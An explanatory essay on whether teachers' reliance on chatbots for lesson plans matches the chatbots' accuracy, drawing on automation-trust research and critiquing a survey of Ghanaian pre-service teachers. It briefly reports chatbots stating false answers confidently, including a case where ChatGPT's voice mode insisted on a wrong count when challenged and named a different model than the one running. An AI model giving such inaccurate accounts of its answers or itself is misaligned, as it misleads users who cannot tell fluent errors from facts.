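# Teachers' reliance on chatbots in lesson planning, and whether it matches the chatbots' accuracy

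## What would it mean for teachers' attitudes to follow a chatbot's accuracy?

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, that uses a large language model to answer typed requests. Many teachers now use chatbots to draft lesson plans, quizzes and worksheets. Some of the output is wrong, and how much varies with the chatbot, the subject and the year. Researchers who study automation have long asked whether pilots and machine operators trust their equipment as much as its reliability warrants. We can likewise ask whether teachers' views of chatbots, and what they do with the drafts, follow the chatbots' accuracy.

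Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for a fifty-minute lesson on the coming of the railways to Britain, with a ten-question quiz and an answer key. Within a minute she has a plan with objectives, a starter activity, a source exercise and the quiz. One question asks when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, and the key correctly gives 1830. Another asks when the station in her own town opened, and the key gives 1847, which is wrong by two years. A third asks how wide Brunel built the tracks of the Great Western Railway. The answer given is correct, but the topic is not on her pupils' syllabus. The three questions look alike on the page, and she has to decide what to keep. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) points out that the teacher is responsible for any mistake in the material once it reaches the class.

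That teacher is invented, but Farooq and colleagues interviewed a computer science teacher at a government school in Punjab, Pakistan, who had much the same experience. He used AI to generate a twelve-question test and found that three or four of the questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests, and he checks the results against the textbook.

### How a wrong answer comes to read well

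Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the words so far, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, uses the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops before the year. If the model adds 1776, it has reproduced a fact from its training text. The same procedure sometimes produces text that is just as fluent but false, which researchers call a hallucination.

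Why the wording holds up when the facts fail is a question that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat mathematically. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them from examples and apply them to new sentences. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text lacks it, the model has no way to work it out. For a simplified setting they prove that, roughly,

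$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once.}$$

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. It will rarely miss a country's capital, because capitals appear often. In the railway quiz, 1830 is a date that appears often, like a capital, while the opening date of the town's station appears rarely, like a birthday.

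The bound describes a model after this initial stage of training. Developers then train it further and often connect it to a web search, and both steps reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors persist because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has a one-in-five chance of naming the right year, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who picks models by their scores will tend to pick the ones that guess. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong answer and none asked for more context.

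So the history teacher gets "1847" in the same tone as "1830", with no note telling her to look it up. Good prose is weak evidence that an answer key is correct, and it misleads teachers most on subjects they know least about. A physics teacher in the Punjab interviews said that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that colleagues without grounding in the subject would pass it on.

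### Attitude, trust, use and reliance

Surveys often run together four things that can come apart.

- Attitude is a general favourable or unfavourable view of a tool. Surveys usually measure it by agreement with statements such as "AI is good for education".
- Trust is the expectation that a tool will do a given task well when the outcome is uncertain. For the history teacher, it is how likely she thinks the answer key is to be right.
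- Use is how often a person turns to the tool, whatever they then do with the output.
- Reliance is acting on an output, for example by teaching from it, with little or no independent checking. Checking means comparing the output with a textbook, syllabus, answer key or one's own knowledge before using it.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on. The review defines trust as a narrow kind of attitude. It concerns a particular agent (a person or a machine) and a particular goal, and it matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. A teacher's general attitude to chatbots is broader and may not match their trust in a chatbot for a particular task. For example, one teacher may think chatbots are bad for schools because pupils cheat with them but still expect a chatbot's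 answer key to be right, while another may enjoy using chatbots but expect frequent errors.

Lee and See use a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how trust leads to reliance. In this scheme, beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, people's confidence in their own ability and other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

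A teacher who doubts a chatbot's answer key may still hand out the quiz because class starts in ten minutes. Raees and Papangelis (2026) acknowledge in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Researchers measure trust with questionnaire scales but can observe reliance directly, as *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) emphasises.

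How often teachers use a chatbot is an even poorer guide to how much they rely on it. If the computer science teacher in Punjab generated a paper every day and compared every question with the textbook, he would use the chatbot heavily but rely on it little. Suppose the history teacher first uses a chatbot the evening before she covers a colleague's geography lesson. She asks for a plan and teaches from it without reading it first, so she relies on it completely. A survey of how often teachers use AI would put him at the top and her at the bottom, even though she relied on the chatbot more.

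### Three ways to follow accuracy

Chatbots' accuracy varies, and so can teachers' trust in them. Let $a_{ikt}$ be the share of items that teacher $i$'s chatbot gets right on task $k$ at time $t$, and let $T_{ikt}$ be the share that the teacher expects it to get right. Calibration is the match between the two. Trust follows accuracy if $T$ changes when $a$ changes, and $a$ can change across teachers, tasks or time.

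Most people take "follow" to mean that attitudes change as accuracy changes over time, since companies keep replacing their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which announced two cheaper members of the GPT-6 family in September 2026, listed factuality among the areas of improvement. A teacher who tried a chatbot in 2023, found wrong dates and never went back has a view of a product that has since changed a great deal. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust tracks such changes.

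Teachers' attitudes should follow a chatbot's accuracy only up to a point. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes some inconsistent answers, along with outdated facts that chatbots presented as current. Teachers can't revise their opinions daily, but it would be reasonable to ask that their trust follow the trend over months, and that they be warier of facts that change, such as the name of a minister or the level of a benefit.

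A chatbot's accuracy also differs between tasks at any one time. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that varies by task. The history teacher shows it if she accepts the chatbot's answer of 1830 without checking, looks up the station and compares the whole quiz with her syllabus. Lee and See distinguish this from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who rates the chatbot seven out of ten on every task has poor resolution, even if seven is the correct average.

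It is hard to tell which tasks a chatbot will do accurately, because what people find easy is a poor guide to what a model gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for Google DeepMind from 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models capable of advanced mathematics still fail some of these prompts on some attempts, most often when the task involves reading an image. A teacher who has seen a chatbot write excellent essay questions might therefore reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to manage a worksheet about a diagram.

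Finally, the accuracy teachers get varies because they use different chatbots for different subjects. OpenAI offers GPT-6 in versions with different balances of capability and cost, and Kelly and colleagues found wide gaps in consistency among the 18 models they tested. Two teachers who both say they use ChatGPT may be getting answers from different models, and they may not know it. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the letter "e" in a word and repeated the count when challenged. The voice mode was running on an older model than the one it named.

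A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on where the teacher works. Full Fact found chatbots presenting rules that apply in one of the United Kingdom's four nations as if they applied in all four. The same answer could be right for a citizenship teacher in Cardiff and wrong for one in Glasgow. If those two teachers disagree about how far to trust chatbots, each may still have the right level of trust for the answers they get.

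A survey with one general question, given to a national sample in two different years, shows little about whether teachers' attitudes follow a chatbot's accuracy, because it only compares averages over teachers and tasks. If mathematics teachers come to trust chatbots more and history teachers come to trust them less, each group with good reason, the average may not change.

### When an unchanged attitude is a fault

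Suppose the history teacher expects eight out of ten answers in a key to be right. If her chatbot gets eight right year after year, she has no reason to change her mind. Keeping the same expectation is a mistake only if the chatbot's accuracy has moved away from it. If the chatbot improves until it gets 19 out of 20 right, she trusts it too little and wastes time on unnecessary checks or throws away good material. If she instead moves to a subject where it gets six out of ten right, her expectation is too high.

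It also matters how much teachers trusted chatbots to begin with. A teacher who expected a chatbot to get eight answers right when it got six trusted it too much, and if the chatbot improved to eight, her expectation would become accurate without changing. So if teachers' views have stayed the same while chatbots have improved, their trust may now be too low, or it may have been too high before. Telling these apart requires measuring trust and accuracy on the same scale, and agreement with "AI is good for education" can't be compared with accuracy in that way.

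Teachers' general attitudes to chatbots also depend on more than accuracy. Teachers may object to chatbots because of cheating or privacy, or because they think planning lessons is how a teacher comes to understand the material. Greater accuracy gives them no reason to drop these objections. If accuracy rises and attitudes don't change, that counts against teachers' judgement only to the extent that their attitudes express an expectation about accuracy.

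### The data a full answer needs

Answering this question fully requires measuring teachers' attitudes and, separately, their trust in the chatbot, along with their behaviour and the chatbot's error rate, for the same teachers and the same tasks. The error rate is the share of outputs, or of items within an output, that are wrong by a stated standard.

A single example shows why all three are needed. Suppose a chatbot writes a ten-question quiz with eight right answers and two wrong ones. A teacher who keeps all ten passes on two errors. This is misuse, which means relying on automation more than its performance warrants. A teacher who throws out the quiz loses eight good questions. This is disuse, which means neglecting automation that would have helped. A third teacher corrects the two errors and keeps the rest. All three teachers might tick "agree" beside the same statement about AI. Counting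 how much each teacher accepts is not enough either. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who always follows an accurate system will do well without ever telling a right answer from a wrong one. To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers need to know whether each item was correct and what the person did with it.

Reliance on a chatbot is hard to measure in lesson planning because a teacher can accept some parts of a plan and change or reject others. She might keep the starter activity, reword the objectives and drop half the quiz. For outputs like these, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes using interaction logs and comparing the text before and after the user's changes. One such comparison is edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. But a teacher may leave a quiz question unedited because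 she looked it up and found it correct, or because she never read it, so researchers would also have to record what she checked.

Measured accuracy also depends on the standard used to judge it. A lesson plan has no official list of right answers, as Farooq and colleagues observe, and its quality depends on the curriculum and the pupils. A marker using an encyclopedia would accept the question about Brunel's tracks, but one using the syllabus would reject it. Researchers call for different remedies for factual errors and curriculum mismatch (content that may be true but does not fit what the class is studying), so they need to count the two separately.

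A study that met these demands might follow teachers of several subjects before and after their chatbot's model changed. Researchers would log each draft with the version that produced it, ask the teacher beforehand how many items she expected to be right, and collect what she eventually taught. Subject specialists would check every item against the facts and the syllabus. Researchers could then see whether each teacher's trust followed accuracy over time, by comparing her responses before and after the change, and across tasks, by comparing her quizzes with her worksheets. If the attitudes come from one group of teachers and the error rates from chatbots that other people tested on other material, researchers can establish only whether two averages moved in the same direction.

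## What are misuse and disuse of automation, and what causes them?

The terms misuse and disuse come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of research on people who work with automatic equipment such as aircraft landing systems. The review divides people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch the equipment on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and takes over before landing. Misuse means relying on the equipment too much, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions, and disuse means relying on it too little. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a job without enough thought for how well the people left in it will perform.

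Lee and See give an example of misuse on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. They also describe disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

Misuse can also take only a few seconds. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with an American Airlines flight descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer, which listed the matching beacons. They picked the top one out of habit, but it was in Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá and hit a mountain.

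Investigators write reports on accidents like these, but usually not on disuse, such as when a mill makes less paper than it could have or a teacher throws away a good quiz. Examples of misuse are therefore probably easier to find, whether or not misuse is more common.

### Workload, false alarms and managers

According to Parasuraman and Riley, trust, mental workload and risk all affect whether a person turns automation on, but these factors interact, and people differ so much that any one person's choice is hard to predict. A busy operator has more reason to leave a task to the machine, though high stakes can discourage this. Some Gulf War soldiers told interviewers that they had turned their automated systems off, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat.

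Parasuraman and Riley attribute poor monitoring, and so misuse, to workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how easily the operator can see its state. An operator has little reason to check a machine that has worked well for months, and checking helps less if the indicators are hard to read. The evidence on visibility is mixed, though. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman varied how conspicuous the signs of failure were, and this made no difference to how much people over-relied on the automation.

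False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds wrongly in only 1% of safe cases. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09,$$

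so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm has drawn a sensible lesson from experience, and she will also ignore the real one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Dzindolet and colleagues report that telling people how trustworthy the alarm was reduced it. A notice under every chatbot answer, warning that it may contain mistakes, has a similar weakness. It appears under the correct 1830 and the incorrect 1847 alike, so it gives the history teacher no help in choosing which to look up.

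Abuse by managers can cause both misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley say that it tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation, so that people do whatever the machine leaves over. For example, a head teacher might buy a planning chatbot and cut an hour of planning time to pay for it. His staff would then have drafts but no time to check them, and some would teach from them unread, which is misuse. If he then ordered every department to use the chatbot, and its first plans for music were poor, the music teachers might file the required plans but teach from their old notes, even for topics where the chatbot would have helped, which is disuse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

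### One chatbot, good at activities and weak at dates

Lee and See connect misuse with trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and disuse with trust that falls short of them. Calibration, resolution and the two kinds of specificity are easiest to distinguish with numbers. For example, a chatbot's classroom activities might work 90% of the time, while its dates are right only 60% of the time.

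- **Calibration:** a teacher's trust in the dates is well calibrated if she expects about six in ten to be right.
- **Functional specificity:** her trust is specific if she has separate expectations for activities and for dates, whatever they are.
- **Resolution:** if she expects 78% for activities and 74% for dates, she has noticed a difference but shrunk a gap of thirty points to four. Her resolution is poor.
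- **Temporal specificity:** if a new version gets 85% of dates right, her trust is specific in time to the extent that her expectation soon rises too.

Now suppose that she expects the same accuracy, 75%, from everything the chatbot produces. That is the correct average over equal numbers of activities and dates, but it is too high for the dates and too low for the activities. She may therefore copy wrong dates (misuse) and reject good activities (disuse) from the same lesson plan.

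Lee and See also group the information people base their trust on into performance (how well the automation has worked so far), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). People with no direct experience of a system rely on reputation and gossip. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information can be volatile, which may help explain why trust in automation sometimes survives failures and sometimes collapses after one.

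### Watching a machine that fails at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

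The researchers varied the percentage of malfunctions the routine detected. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, it was always 87.5% for some participants, always 56.25% for others, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine had a variable rate. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

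People over-relied on the routine whether it missed 44% of malfunctions or 12.5%, but they stayed alert when its reliability changed over time. If teachers behaved like this, those with a steadily poor chatbot would check it no more than those with a steadily good one, so their reliance would not match the chatbot's accuracy. But Dzindolet and colleagues cite experiments by Riley and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which people were more likely to over-rely on a more reliable system.

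Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, a word that earlier research had used for a state of low suspicion. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked the automation less often than was sensible. There is also evidence that a complacent attitude and poor monitoring are separate. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on how readily they trust automation. Lee and See report that when the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but leave this for others to investigate.

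### Following the aid against the instruments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term automation bias in 1996 for people's tendency to use a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of seeking out and weighing information themselves. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not signal it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

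*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both misuse and disuse. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six occasions. The experimenters told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

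Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. This is good evidence of misuse, because the instruments were never wrong and a student who looked at them could have avoided every one of these errors.

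Overall, students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68. They relied on the aid too much even though, on average, they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who made more errors also tended to agree that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring and that it helped them respond more accurately. A teacher's modest estimate of a chatbot's accuracy therefore does not show that the teacher is checking what it produces.

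In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Working with a partner did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them made fewer commission errors, following 2.59 of six wrong instructions compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed unannounced events just as often.

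### Comparing the machine with oneself

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that a person decides whether to rely on an automated aid by comparing how reliable she thinks the aid is, $\hat r_{\text{aid}}$, with how reliable she thinks she is, $\hat r_{\text{self}}$. Other things being equal, she relies on the aid when $\hat r_{\text{aid}} > \hat r_{\text{self}}$, and she ought to when its true reliability is higher than hers, $r_{\text{aid}} > r_{\text{self}}$. Misuse happens when she wrongly believes the aid is better than she is, and disuse when she wrongly believes it is worse.

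Both beliefs are prone to error. People tend to overrate their own ability and to expect a great deal of a machine they have not yet worked with. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would get imperfect help in judging 200 photographs, either from a computer or from a previous participant. Students expected the computer to make about 14 errors and the person about 46.

The photographs showed the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and about half contained a camouflaged soldier. Each stayed on screen for three quarters of a second. In one experiment, students saw the computer's answer before giving their own, and the computer was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students erred on 27% of the photographs the computer got wrong and 13% of those it got right, and this pattern held at all three levels of reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as more misuse than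 disuse, but the two error rates don't establish that. A student who saw nothing in the photographs and always followed a computer that was right 90% of the time would be choosing as well as she could, yet she would err on every photograph the computer got wrong and no others.

The result reversed when students gave their own answers first and saw the computer's afterwards. At the end they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the computer's on ten photographs picked at random, with fifty cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had just learned that the computer had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of participants in one of these experiments explained that they trusted the computer less than themselves, and some felt obliged to earn the reward by their own work. The order of the answers may explain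 the reversal, but the comparison is only suggestive because one experiment recorded judgements of single photographs and the other recorded a single choice about whose answers to use.

In three later studies, published as *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and others gave students the same kind of task. The results help to connect the high expectations with the later rejection. Participants initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it. In Lee and See's terms, participants had seen the aid's performance, and the explanation gave them information about its process. But the explanation did not make the aid more accurate, so a good explanation could also increase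 reliance on a poor aid.

People can also keep using or avoiding automation out of habit, even when the evidence changes. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days, with one subsystem failing occasionally. Participants rarely changed which subsystems they ran by hand and which they left to the machine, even after a failure. Across the whole group, though, this choice was related to how capable they thought the machine was compared with themselves.

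The last part of Dzindolet and colleagues' framework concerns effort: they expect people to rely on an aid more when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks, and less when success brings large rewards or failure carries heavy penalties. The two experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues support the prediction about people busy with other tasks. The predictions about rewards and penalties were untested when Dzindolet and colleagues made them.

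### From the cockpit to the lesson plan

Lesson planning differs from these experiments in three ways. The aids in the experiments had a fixed task, failed at a rate the researchers set, and could be quickly checked against a right answer. In Skitka's simulation, for example, a student who looked at a gauge could see at once whether it was in the red, and so whether the aid was wrong.

A teacher may ask a chatbot for a starter activity, then an answer key, then a simpler version of a historical source. Researchers can count how often she accepts a wrong date, as Skitka did with wrong instructions, but they cannot do the same with an activity that is merely dull. Departing from the chatbot's plan is not always disuse. A teacher may be right to drop the source exercise if her class has not understood the starter. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field for treating variation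 in how people work as a liability, although few of the field's own remedies would succeed without that variation.

Nobody can give a teacher a failure rate for the chatbot either, because the rate changes with the subject, the task and the model. Variable reliability kept people alert in the simulator, but a chatbot's uneven accuracy probably won't do the same for teachers. The participants in the simulator could see malfunctions on their screens, whereas a teacher finds out that accuracy has dropped only if she is already checking.

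Lesson planning differs from these settings most in its feedback. People soon find out that an alarm was false, because nothing happens, whereas a wrong date for the opening of a station can go unnoticed in a quiz for years. This suggests that teachers will reject chatbots for obvious faults, such as an activity that needs equipment the school doesn't own, and rely too much on them for facts, because wrong facts look like correct ones. Both reactions could have little to do with the chatbots' real error rates. This is an inference from research on cockpits and photographs, and only data from teachers can test it.

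Some of the theory should carry over well to teachers' use of chatbots. Calibration, resolution and specificity apply to any tool whose accuracy can be measured, item by item if necessary. Teachers planning lessons in the evening have competing tasks, as pilots do. They also see the chatbot's draft before writing their own, and the students in Skitka's simulation followed wrong instructions that likewise came before their own judgment.

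Teachers also compare the chatbot with themselves. When the history teacher covers a geography lesson, she has little confidence in her own knowledge, so she is likely to follow the chatbot in the subject where she is least able to catch its errors. Following it may still be better than guessing. But the students judging photographs had to choose between the computer's judgment and their own, with no chance to look at the picture again. The teacher can open a textbook, so the more important choice for her is often whether to accept the chatbot's answer or spend a few minutes checking a source more reliable than both the chatbot and her own knowledge.

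### The job that is left

Well before most of these experiments, Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks nobody could automate. One such task is watching for the machine's failures. Bainbridge pointed to studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

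The half-hour limit matters less for a teacher reading a two-page plan than for someone watching a dial all night, but the wider argument applies closely. When the history teacher writes ten quiz questions herself, she chooses events she knows about. Checking ten questions from a chatbot is harder, because she has to find the two wrong answers and some of the questions will be about events she doesn't know.

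Monitoring also takes knowledge, which Bainbridge said develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that operators were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. In schools, an experienced teacher notices that an activity will take twice the time allotted because she has run similar ones. Trainee teachers might not develop that knowledge if they learn to plan by editing chatbot drafts.

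Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so that operators could tell when to step in, but a chatbot's wrong date is hard to notice in fluent prose. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She worried most about operators who could not check the computer in real time, because it decided faster than they could and used more information. The history teacher can check the chatbot's answers, but at perhaps two minutes per station, checking all ten would take about twenty minutes, on an evening when she turned to the chatbot to save time.

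## What did the survey that found more use but unchanged attitudes measure?

In *Generative AI as a Learning Buddy and Teaching Assistant*, Nyaaba, Shi and colleagues (2024) surveyed pre-service teachers (students in a teacher-training programme) in Ghana about generative AI, which includes chatbots and other programs that produce text or images on request. They concluded that older students and those further along in their programme may use it more often, but that "their perceptions of the application remain unchanged". However, they surveyed each person only once, so they could not have seen whether anyone's perceptions changed. The survey therefore does not show whether students' opinions respond to experience or to the chatbots' accuracy.

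### One questionnaire, 167 students

The 167 students came from four institutions and were all taking a four-year degree for future high-school teachers. Nyaaba and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruiting students who were easy to reach, and sent out an online form over WhatsApp. They acknowledge that the sample does not represent even the students at those four institutions.

The students answered two questions about how often they used generative AI in a week, one about their own studies and one about teaching. The options were "never", "rarely" (once a week), "sometimes" (at most two days), "often" (at most three days) and "very often" (every day). Someone who used it on five days had no matching option. For teaching, 32 students chose "never", 18 "rarely", 61 "sometimes", 31 "often" and 25 "very often". They used it more for their studies, where 50 chose "very often" and 20 "never".

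The researchers describe these answers as showing "varying reliance", but the questions measured use. They didn't ask the students whether they checked the chatbots' output or what they did with it.

The students also described in their own words what generative AI was useful for in teaching. Ninety mentioned finding teaching resources, 58 mentioned assessment strategies, 44 mentioned lesson objectives and 43 mentioned lesson plans. Those 43 are about a quarter of the 167 students; the paper's figure of 16% is their share of all 270 answers. Some of them may not have planned a lesson this way, because the sample question in the paper asks where generative AI "is or will be" most useful.

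### Two regressions

Nyaaba and colleagues used regressions to estimate how use and attitude each varied with age, gender and year of study. No first-years were on campus at the time, so the researchers compared third-years and fourth-years with second-years. The odds ratios and intervals below are calculated from their published coefficients (B) and standard errors (SE).

| Outcome | Third-years against second-years | Fourth-years against second-years |
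|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use in teaching | B = 2.121, p = .0019, odds ratio 8.3 | B = 1.674, p = .0140, odds ratio 5.3 |
| Frequency of use in own studies | B = 1.605, p = .0137, odds ratio 5.0 | B = 0.709, p = .2740, odds ratio 2.0 |
| Attitude score, from 1 to 5 | B = −0.06, SE 0.17, 95% interval −0.39 to 0.27 | B = −0.06, SE 0.17, 95% interval −0.39 to 0.27 |

In the model, a male student aged 21 to 25 has about a 32% chance of using generative AI for teaching at least "sometimes" in his second year, 79% in his third and 71% in his fourth. Compared with second-years of the same age group and gender, the odds of such use (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are $e^{2.121} \approx 8.3$ times as high for third-years and $e^{1.674} \approx 5.3$ times as high for fourth-years. Because these are ratios of odds, they don't mean that third-years use it eight times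 as often.

If third-years and second-years used generative AI equally often, a coefficient at least as far from zero as 2.121 would turn up in only about two samples in a thousand. So the second-years probably used it less for teaching, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 95% interval is about 2.2 to 32 for the odds ratio of 8.3, and about 1.4 to 20 for the odds ratio of 5.3.

The paper also gives predicted probabilities for particular kinds of student, but those for teaching appear to come from the model for studying. For example, it gives a probability of about 25% that a second-year woman aged 21 to 25 never uses generative AI for teaching. The coefficients for studying produce exactly that figure, while those for teaching produce about 64%.

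For attitude, the coefficient is a difference in points on a scale from 1 to 5. Third-years and fourth-years each scored 0.06 points lower than second-years on average. The interval means that the data are compatible with later-year students being anywhere from 0.39 points less favourable to 0.27 points more favourable. The methods section describes scores standardised to an average of zero, but the results put the second-years' average at 3.58, so this regression must have used the original scale. The results also list separate baselines for gender, year and age, which suggests three regressions instead of one. If so, the comparison of attitudes between years does not adjust for age or gender, although the comparison of use does.

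### No detected difference is not the same as no difference

Nyaaba and colleagues correctly write that they failed to reject the hypothesis that attitudes do not differ by year, but in their discussion they treat this result as evidence of "universal acceptance". To show that two groups have the same attitude, researchers need to decide the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.2 points, this interval would extend past it in both directions. The published standard errors imply that students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a gap of 0.39 would be fairly large.

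The interval is wide mainly because the sample had only about 11 second-years, compared with about 60 third-years and 96 fourth-years. If one of the 11 had scored a point lower, the second-years' average would have dropped by 0.09, and the later years would have been slightly more favourable than the second-years instead of slightly less.

The evidence on age is even weaker. The youngest group (16 to 20) had about four people and the oldest (31 to 35) about six. The odds of more frequent use for studying were about 23 times as high in the oldest group as in the youngest, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 260. The difference in use for teaching was not statistically significant.

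Use did not rise steadily through the programme either. The coefficients are higher for third-years than for fourth-years, both for use in teaching and for use in their own studies. Fourth-years' use in their own studies did not differ significantly from that of second-years.

### Comparing year groups and following people

A much larger sample would narrow the intervals, but comparing students in different years would still not show how anyone had changed. For example, the fourth-years might have risen from an average attitude score of 3.0 two years ago to 3.5 now, while the current second-years already average 3.5 because they used chatbots at school. A survey taken today would find no difference between the two groups, even though the fourth-years had become more favourable.

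Conversely, groups can differ even though nobody has changed. Nyaaba and colleagues note that third-years and final-years do more classroom teaching than second-years. A student with no lessons to teach has little reason to ask a chatbot for a lesson plan, and may start asking in the first week of a school placement without having learned anything new about chatbots.

Hsu and Gorman (2026), in *Placement stress and year-level differences in pre-service teachers' use of generative AI*, describe an Irish degree in which first-years attend school on seven Mondays and then for a two-week block. Third-years spend ten weeks in schools, and by the fourth year students are teaching full days. They surveyed 190 students across the four years and interviewed eight. Students in the first two years gave more cautious accounts of generative AI, and those in the last two described more pragmatic use. The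 researchers do not interpret this difference as one group of students developing over time, since the years also differ in placement experience and support.

*From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) reports a survey repeated each year with the same core questions, which tracks only students' average answers. To find out whether individual students change, researchers have to question the same people again.

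The students in Ghana all answered the same survey, so second-years and fourth-years had the same generation of chatbots available to them. Even a precise finding that attitudes were identical across year groups would therefore not show that attitudes stay the same when chatbots become more accurate.

### What the attitude score adds up

The attitude score is the average of 12 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nyaaba and colleagues counted an average above 3 as positive and one below 3 as negative. The statements cover:

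- **Learning:** generative AI could improve the student's content knowledge, has helped with complex topics and provides more reading materials.
- **Teaching:** it could improve teaching skills, has made the student more confident in preparing and teaching, and should be part of their courses.
- **Colleagues:** the student needs less help from colleagues (one statement about studying and two about teaching).
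- **Drawbacks:** it is expensive, its information involves "inaccuracy and distrust", and students might cheat and fail to develop critical or creative skills.

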